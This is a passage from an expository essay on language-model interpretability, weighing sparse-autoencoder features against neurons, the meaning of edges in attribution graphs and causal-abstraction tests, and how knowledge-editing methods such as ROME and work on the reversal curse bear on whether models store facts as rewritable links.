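A defender of SAEs can fairly object that all of these rival methods require someone to know in advance what to look for. An SAE is most useful when nobody does. It might show a researcher that a model tracks Supreme Court citations. The researcher could then collect examples and train a probe. That is a good use for a dictionary, but the feature has served as a clue to the concept, which the probe now represents.

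Steering also raises a doubt about whether a direction has a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer common language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. These results conflict with the usual picture, in which a stronger push along a direction should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two directions should mean both concepts at once.

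Hewitt deliberately searched for such vectors, and nobody would expect a typical SAE feature to behave as badly. But his result shows that the claim "this direction means Texas" is incomplete unless it specifies a range of strengths. Grindrod's worry about the Golden Gate experiment was that it used strengths outside the usual range.

### Back to the neurons

The problems with dictionary size, random seeds and absorption all arise because the dictionary has to be trained. Neurons avoid these problems because they are already part of the model, but researchers mostly gave up on neurons because so many seemed to mix unrelated things. Anthropic (2023), introducing its early work on SAEs, gave the example of a neuron in an image model that was active for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

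In 2026 several groups concluded that this view was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes further. Cammarata had helped find the best-known early example of superposition, in which a network seemed to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it, and that nothing later in the network recovers the car from that combination. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have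 two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because both the models and the tools have changed since then.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test has the same weakness as the Houston example, since random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the agents worked from the descriptions to produce new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

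In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts that activate this neuron mix hacking with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both. An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention "John".

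Neurons also work reasonably well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

Neurons answer the objection about units at least in part, because they meet one of Leask and colleagues' three conditions, uniqueness. Everyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons, with no SAE seed or dictionary size to choose. The axes aren't arbitrary either, because an MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons beforehand would change the result.

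Neurons give a complete description of the MLP layers, because their contributions add up to an MLP's output with no reconstruction error. They leave out attention, which moves information between words. A complete description may also be far too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to predict nearly as well as they do with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Arora and colleagues' circuit of 100 neurons covers one grammatical rule, and a graph of everything that contributes to a single word could be thousands of times larger.

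Cammarata admits that whether neurons are *atomic* depends on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one function with some offshoots or as three functions. In the image models he trained at different sizes, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. This looks much like feature splitting, except that the division depends on the size of the model rather than the dictionary size a researcher chose. That is a clear improvement if the question is how a particular model divides up cars.

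The architecture doesn't provide the labels, though. The neuron for "John" is designated L28 n2760, the kind of arbitrary identifier, or gensym, that McDermott wanted, and someone still has to decide whether to name it after its inputs or its effects. That decision also depends on the text they use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people wanted to interpret these models partly to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

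## What does an edge in a circuit assert?

Even if every node in a circuit had the right label, Woods's question about what links mean would still apply to the arrows. The designer of a semantic network at least intended each link to mean something, but nobody chose a meaning for the arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin", so we should look for its meaning in the calculation that produced it.

### Computing the Dallas arrows

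The Dallas graph describes a stand-in for the original model, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. By itself, the stand-in is a rough copy. When Ameisen and colleagues built one for a small research model and tested it on prompts that excluded the easy ones, the best version chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

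Ameisen and colleagues therefore use error nodes to correct the stand-in for one prompt at a time, and hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed. The corrected stand-in gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently. They compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve but may diverge from it farther away.

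Here is an invented example for a single "say Austin" feature, in which each edge is, as before, the source's activity times a weight.

| Source | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Say Houston | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |

The edges add up to an input of 3.5. These features have a threshold, so suppose this one is active only when its input is above 2. Without "say a capital", its input would be 2.3, and it would stay active. Without "Texas", its input would be 1.5, and it would switch off. Removing "Texas" therefore lowers the feature's activity by 3.5, although the Texas edge is only 2.0. Even inside the stand-in, an edge is the source's contribution to a feature's input, which can differ from how much the feature's activity would change if the source were removed.

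A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. Ignoring signs, it divides each edge by the total of all edges into the same feature, which gives Texas a share of 2.0 out of 4.7, or about 43%. To get a node's influence, it multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output and adds the results. It then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and prunes the edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these cut-offs by hand. Typically, a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges remain. When researchers then sort the nodes into groups such as "Texas", each arrow between two groups combines many edges. Two groups with no arrow between them may still be connected, but too weakly for the edges to survive pruning.

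The graph also omits some influences for other reasons. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Claude continues with "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph has an arrow from "Sally" to "say Sally" but doesn't show the role of "Aunt", because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. By default, it also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters, as when a familiar name suppresses Claude's "can't answer" features. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

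The edges also depend on the kind of stand-in model used. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a stand-in with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. A stand-in whose features write across layers reduced these to features in the first layer. The layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer graph did not. If these features reinforce each other in the original model too, the cross-layer graph is wrong to omit it.

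### From Texas to Austin

The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" represents how much of the input to the "say Austin" features comes from the Texas features, on this prompt and in this stand-in model. That meaning is exact, whereas readers of Woods's HEIGHT link had to guess whether it led to a value or a condition.

A further reading of the arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" is "has as its capital", but this fits badly because a second arrow, from "say a capital" to "say Austin", would then have nothing to add. The Texas arrow may mean only that Texas makes "Austin" more likely, as it presumably does "Houston". If the capital relation is in the graph at all, it is in how the two arrows combine.

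Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Claude itself support this. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, it named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "Dallas" also reduced the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas", so the two paths are at least partly separate.

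The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This result comes from Claude itself, whereas the graph's arrows describe the stand-in. It is also hard to explain if Claude had memorised that sentences about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", because the later steps took a different state and produced that state's capital. However, it is evidence about the path as a whole and doesn't show that any one edge represents the capital relation.

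The experiments are also less precise than the arrows. Setting a feature to zero often changed little, so the researchers pushed features to negative values and often activated new ones well above their usual level. Features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated even more strongly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. The direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to agree with the graph, so the informative results are the effects further downstream.

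Ameisen and colleagues checked this more broadly by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But when they disturbed the stand-in and the original model in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later and increasingly diverged after that. So an arrow is a fair guide to effects in nearby layers but is less reliable for effects many layers later.

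### Other things called edges

Other researchers draw similar diagrams with arrows that mean something else. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They measured the model's preference between two verbs:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

A feature's effect is the change in m when its activity on "The teacher" is replaced by its activity on "The teachers". If m rises from −2 to −0.5, the effect is 1.5. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they estimated the effects from the model's gradients, then averaged them over many examples. They scored each edge similarly, by how much of the change in m passes through it. If one feature strongly drives another, the edge between them is strong in the Dallas graph, but in their graph it is close to zero if the second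 feature doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are".

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on these tasks. But the circuit drawn and labelled for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes and accounted for only 21% of performance, measured against the full model and a model with every node set to its average.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. They drew an edge between two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the words of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. This threshold is easy to meet in a short prompt, because two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whether or not either affects the other.

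The edges joined the features into clusters, which the researchers could replace to change the model's answers. When asked about China's capital, the model answered "Abuja" if they replaced the China cluster with the Nigeria cluster, "Chinese" if they replaced the "capital" cluster with the "language" cluster, and "English" if they replaced both. Across the country questions, changing the country worked 96% of the time, changing the relation 93%, and changing both 90%. For verbs, with relations such as "past tense" and "antonym", changing the verb worked 48% of the time, changing the relation 23%, and changing both 19%.

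In a semantic network, "has as its capital" would be a link between China and Beijing. In the circuit, this relation is a cluster of nodes, mostly in the later layers, which the model combines with a country. Deng and colleagues changed clusters but did not test individual edges, so their success supports the groups and provides little evidence about the edges inside them.

An edge can also be a weight. Two features in the Dallas stand-in have a fixed connection through the residual stream that is the same for every prompt. One might hope to read these weights as permanent links, but many of the largest connect features that never activate together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight V by a measure of joint activity:

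V × average(a(s) × a(t)) / average(a(t))

where a(s) and a(t) are the activities of the source and the target. A pair that is never active together scores zero, however large its weight. The cost is that a tiny weight can score highly if its two features are often active together, and the measure handles inhibition poorly.

A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses this score. On a question about the colour of grass, two features were active, and both had example passages and favoured output words that were all about green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. Their strongest onward connections explain the difference. The first feature led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second led to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When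 the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then had a language model rank the features in ten such groups by how likely each was to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only example passages and 0.381 when also given the onward connections. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that edges help to define a node, as Woods's structural links do. A reader still has to understand the labels of the features those edges lead to, and in the green example the test was whether the connections led to the right prediction about hex codes.

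| Kind of edge | What an arrow from s to t means | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | On this prompt, s supplies part of t's input | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Total effect | Changing s, and letting everything between respond, changes t | Experiments by Lindsey and colleagues |
| Effect on the answer | Changing s changes the output by way of t | Marks and colleagues |
| Weight | s pushes t by a fixed amount per unit of activity | The connections inside the stand-in |
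| Weight and joint activity | s has a connection to t, and they are active together | Anthropic |
| Correlation | s and t rise and fall together | Deng and colleagues |

One diagram can mix several of these. Lindsey and colleagues print their experimental results on the same diagrams as the arrows. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is a direct effect in the stand-in, while the percentage beside "Texas" is a total effect in Claude. The arrow itself sums the fixed connection through the residual stream and whatever attention carried across on this prompt. The papers give the definitions, but a reader who looks only at the diagram has the same problem as with Woods's HEIGHT and HIT links.

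### Testing a whole algorithm

One can also start from the reading one wants to defend and ask what would make it true. For the Dallas prompt it has two steps:

state = the state that contains the city

answer = the capital of that state

The arrow from "state" to "answer" now stands for a function that takes any state and returns its capital, so it is much closer to a link that means "has as its capital".

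Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out an algorithm like this one. It requires a mapping from each variable, such as "state", to part of the network's activations. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains as swapping the representation from one input into the model while it processes another. Researchers would run the network on the Oakland prompt, save the activations matched to "state", and insert them while the network processes the Dallas prompt. The same swap in the algorithm changes the state to California and the answer to Sacramento, so if the network carries out the algorithm, it should also answer Sacramento.

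*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. With fifty states, there are 2,450 ways to swap one state for another, and a network that agreed with the algorithm on 2,205 of them would score 90%. The California experiment was a looser version of this kind of swap, because the researchers chose the strength of the features instead of copying the activations across.

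This is the best answer to Woods so far, because it specifies what would make the arrow false. It also holds up under McDermott's renaming, since every swap would give the same result if we called the function G0034 and listed its 50 pairs of states and cities. But a high score shows only that an algorithm fits the network, and other algorithms might also fit.

### Many explanations of one network

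Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, such as:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The first computes "A or B" along the way and the second doesn't, so they make different claims about what happens inside the network.

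The researchers cut away parts of the network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activity, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 placements that passed every interchange test.

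The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

That last result suggests why XOR may be an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong, whereas an account of state capitals has to get 50 answers right. Also, a circuit that works after the rest of the network has been removed need not be the one the intact network relies on, and several could be running in parallel. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may be different, but say someone would have to show why.

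The evidence from real language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but finds that they compute the same function, which would make the choice between them fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. The same paper describes an encouraging result by Arora and colleagues, who traced circuits through neurons instead of learned features. They also found small groups that represent the intermediate steps from a city to its state's capital, and could change the output by steering those groups, so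 finding the step through the state doesn't depend on using one kind of dictionary.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people's professions apart, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to be about gender. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to guessing. This result would hold even if another circuit explained the classifier equally well.

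*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts usefulness as a fair standard, but adds that a test of usefulness still needs a comparison with chance. It sets a stricter standard for the claim that a network implements one particular algorithm, which requires evidence that singles that algorithm out. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always achieve this, because in one of the paper's examples the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other under a symmetry of the model. The strong latent-network reading needs such evidence because it holds that a labelled diagram is *the* program the model runs.

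### Mappings that do too much

The other weak point is the mapping between the algorithm and the network. Researchers usually restrict it to linear functions such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves that task.

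The main assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A complicated enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations and make each swap produce the output the algorithm requires, so the mapping does the computation that the network was supposed to do.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings, using a task in which a language model must work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear mapping, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. We can therefore get a perfect score on interchange interventions without learning anything about how a model solves a problem.

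One reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is that the theorem proves only that a mapping exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. This reply has limited force, because they scored their trained mappings on examples held back from training.

It seems better to keep the mapping simple. On the same task, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, so they distinguished a model that had learned something from one that hadn't. However, linear mappings may miss variables that a model encodes in a more complicated way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, though people who search mostly with linear tools would be unlikely to find one. *Parasite Features*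 (2026) found that some linear mappings create false pathways too, including one in which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Sutter and colleagues observe that this repeats the old dispute about probes. Hewitt and Liang's large probes could memorise random tags, and a large mapping can similarly memorise an algorithm. Researchers can take the same precaution by testing whether the method still succeeds on a random network.

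The Dallas graph is less exposed to this problem because its features were trained without any hypothesis about states and capitals. The researchers still had some freedom in deciding which features to group as "Texas", but far less than they would have had by training a mapping to fit the hypothesis.

### Edges that are weights

If much of the difficulty comes from working backwards from a dense network, one could instead train a network whose connections are easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A node in their circuits is a single neuron or channel of the model, and an edge is a nonzero weight.

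The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced every node outside a circuit with its average activity, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance.

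Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues inferred from the edges that in a very long list the average would become too small, so the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Nobody had yet seen the model make this mistake, but it did when tested, and so did dense models of similar ability.

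In these models, an edge is a permanent part of the network that produces the answer. It needs no stand-in or error nodes, and it includes the connections that decide where attention goes, which the Dallas graph takes as given. The absence of an edge also becomes informative, because where the weight is zero there is no direct connection. (The drawn circuit still leaves some edges out. Its main components in the quotation-mark example have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine.)

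"Quote detector" is a label that a person gave neuron 985, not something the weights contain, and the researchers had to check it against the text that activates the neuron, as they would for any other feature. Some nodes still have several functions, particularly in the circuits for harder tasks. A positive weight also does not show whether it stands for "is a kind of", "is the capital of" or only "makes more likely".

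Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. To study an ordinary dense model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. But the sparse model is then a stand-in again, so its weights are a hypothesis about the dense model, just as the Dallas arrows are a hypothesis about Claude.

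## Do stored facts behave like links that can be rewritten?

The Dallas arrows describe a single prompt, but a model that contained a symbolic network would also have to store lasting facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas. If it stores them as links, researchers should be able to rewrite one. The usual example is the Eiffel Tower:

EIFFEL TOWER — LOCATED-IN → PARIS

PARIS — CAPITAL-OF → FRANCE

ROME — CAPITAL-OF → ITALY

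Suppose someone redirects the first link to "Rome". A program that follows the links will now put the tower in Italy. If it can also follow links backwards, it will list the tower among the sights of Rome instead of Paris. The Louvre's location will not change. So if a model stores facts as links, rewriting one fact should change everything that depends on it and nothing else. Researchers have tested this on language models through knowledge editing, changing a model's weights so that it states a different fact.

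### How ROME moves the tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (short for rank-one model editing). They began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model first runs normally, and the researchers record its activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore some of the recorded activations:

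effect = P(Seattle with noise and restored activations) − P(Seattle with noise)

A large effect means the restored activations carry information the model needs for its answer. Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found large effects at the end of the prompt, as one would expect, and at the last word of the subject. At that word, the MLPs in the middle layers mattered most. They concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies what is needed to the end of the prompt.

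An MLP has two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", the first half of the MLP produces a list of activations k, the key, and W turns it into a vector v = Wk, the value. To move the tower, they needed a new matrix Ŵ that turns the tower's key k* into a new value v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible. The solution is

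Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, as estimated from Wikipedia. The update has "rank one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

Suppose, for simplicity, that C is the identity matrix, all keys have length 1, and the dot product of the Louvre's key and the tower's is 0.3. The update then adds 0.3 × (v* − Wk*) to the Louvre's value, which is 30% of the change made to the tower's. The real C reduces this side effect by steering the update away from directions that many keys share.

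To get k*, Meng and colleagues averaged the tower's key over 50 short random openings. They found v* by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty is needed because the model produces the key when it processes the tower's name, before it reaches "is located in", so the layer has no separate entry for the tower's location. ROME replaces everything the layer contributes about the tower, and the search for v* has to preserve the parts that aren't about location. A link in a semantic network belongs to one relation, so ROME rewrites something broader than a link.

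They scored the method on a collection of 21,919 false statements called CounterFact. These are the results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, where fine-tuning means ordinary further training on the new fact:

| Test | Before editing | After ROME | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new answer beats the old one on the edited statement | 16.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| It also does so when the statement is rephrased | 18.6% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
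| Similar subjects, such as the Louvre, keep their true answer | 83.0% | 78.9% | 10.3% |

ROME did much better than fine-tuning at avoiding changes to facts about other subjects. But each test compares only two answers, so an edited model passes the first test even if it gives "Rome" a probability of only 2% and "Paris" 1%.

The text that edited models wrote was more impressive. GPT-J had been edited only to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it suggested a train to Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin. It also placed the tower across from the Vatican.

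*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when prompts didn't name the Eiffel Tower, the edited model mentioned the Colosseum in response to prompts about Rome but still placed the tower in Paris in response to prompts about Paris. In another test, the edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model said "English" when the prompt used her name, but "French" when it identified her by a film she had been in. Meng and colleagues themselves say that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing both what the model says about the Space Needle and what it says about Seattle's landmark takes two edits.

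### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing, because its edits worked where tracing had located the facts. Hase and colleagues tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and checked whether edits worked better at layers where tracing had indicated that more of the fact was stored.

The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

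One reason for caution is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained.

If a fact were a link stored in one place, editing a different place shouldn't change it. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change at one layer can override the contributions of other layers, since they all add to the same running total. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can produce the new answer, but this is weak evidence that the old answer came from there. They still consider tracing useful, but think it answers a different question than editing does.

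*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a result that fits this view. Over ten edits in a row, choosing layers by their gradients gave 7.9% better overall results than choosing them by causal mediation, the family of methods that includes causal tracing. A gradient measures how much a small change would affect the answer, which is closer to what an editor needs to know.

### Siblings and headquarters

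Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to check what else changes after an edit. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They test whether the model

- makes Prince the sibling of Carminowe
- gives Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling
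- names Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- gives the same answer for "Prince Rogers Nelson"
- remembers that Tyka Nelson is also Prince's sibling
- leaves his mother unchanged.

They counted only cases in which the edit itself had worked and the model had known the other facts beforehand. Even so, the editing methods' average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. The methods did well on other names for the subject, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical consequences were much harder, especially for famous subjects. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

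An edit could also disturb related knowledge without updating it. If an edit changed only one isolated association, we would expect the model to keep giving its old answers to related questions. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on Meta's LLaMA model, and the model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with words like "unknown", and in the other 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

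Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains in *MQuAKE*. One question was in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. They edited two facts, making James Watt the creator and moving the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Watt worked for the university, so the right answer became "Beijing".

After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts. Each test question depended on a chain of facts, and for 84.6% of the questions GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain. But it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly, down from 40.5% before editing. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it answered 19.9% correctly, down from 39.5%.

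The way ROME works suggests an explanation. The edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, and a chained question often doesn't contain that name. If the model writes "the creator of WALL-E is James Watt" and then "James Watt worked for the University of Glasgow", the university's name is now in the text, so the edit to its headquarters can take effect. This doesn't account for everything, since the model still did only half as well as before.

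### The reversal curse

One might blame the one-way edits on ROME, but ordinary training has a similar result. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", so that no model could have seen them before. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, with 30 phrasings of each. They then asked questions in both orders:

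| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was trained on facts that put the name before the description, and was then given the description and asked for the name, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the data. Including other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern, didn't help.

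Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often these facts appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

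Models easily infer that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt. The reversal curse comes from how training stores the fact. Berglund and colleagues contrast this with a traditional knowledge graph (a modern relative of the semantic network), which respects the symmetry. But links can be one-way, as Quillian's pointers were. The reversal curse is therefore compatible with stored pointers, though it rules out the idea that learning "A is B" gives the model a single record that it can look up from either end.

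This limitation depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. Such a model may still store two one-way associations where other models store one.

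### Knowledge neurons and tooth pain

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues proposed an even more local form of storage. They argued that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in a model's MLPs, and that adjusting those neurons changes how strongly the model expresses the fact.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar, where it worked just as well. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often goes with a plural one. The neuron seemed to reflect which words usually occur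 together more than the grammatical rule.

Editing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's word choices on the grammar tests. Earlier tests of the method on facts had found success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%.

Niu and colleagues also ran tests of ROME that the original scores did not cover. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that one should see a lawyer to treat a toothache. When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain" in the prompt, the model recommended a dentist again. After they edited the model to make Rome the capital of Canada, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

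I find the second half of that last test unconvincing. Rome is the capital of Italy, so someone who accepted that it was also the capital of Canada could reasonably complete the sentence either way. The Ottawa result is clearer, since Canada has one capital and the edit had just moved it.

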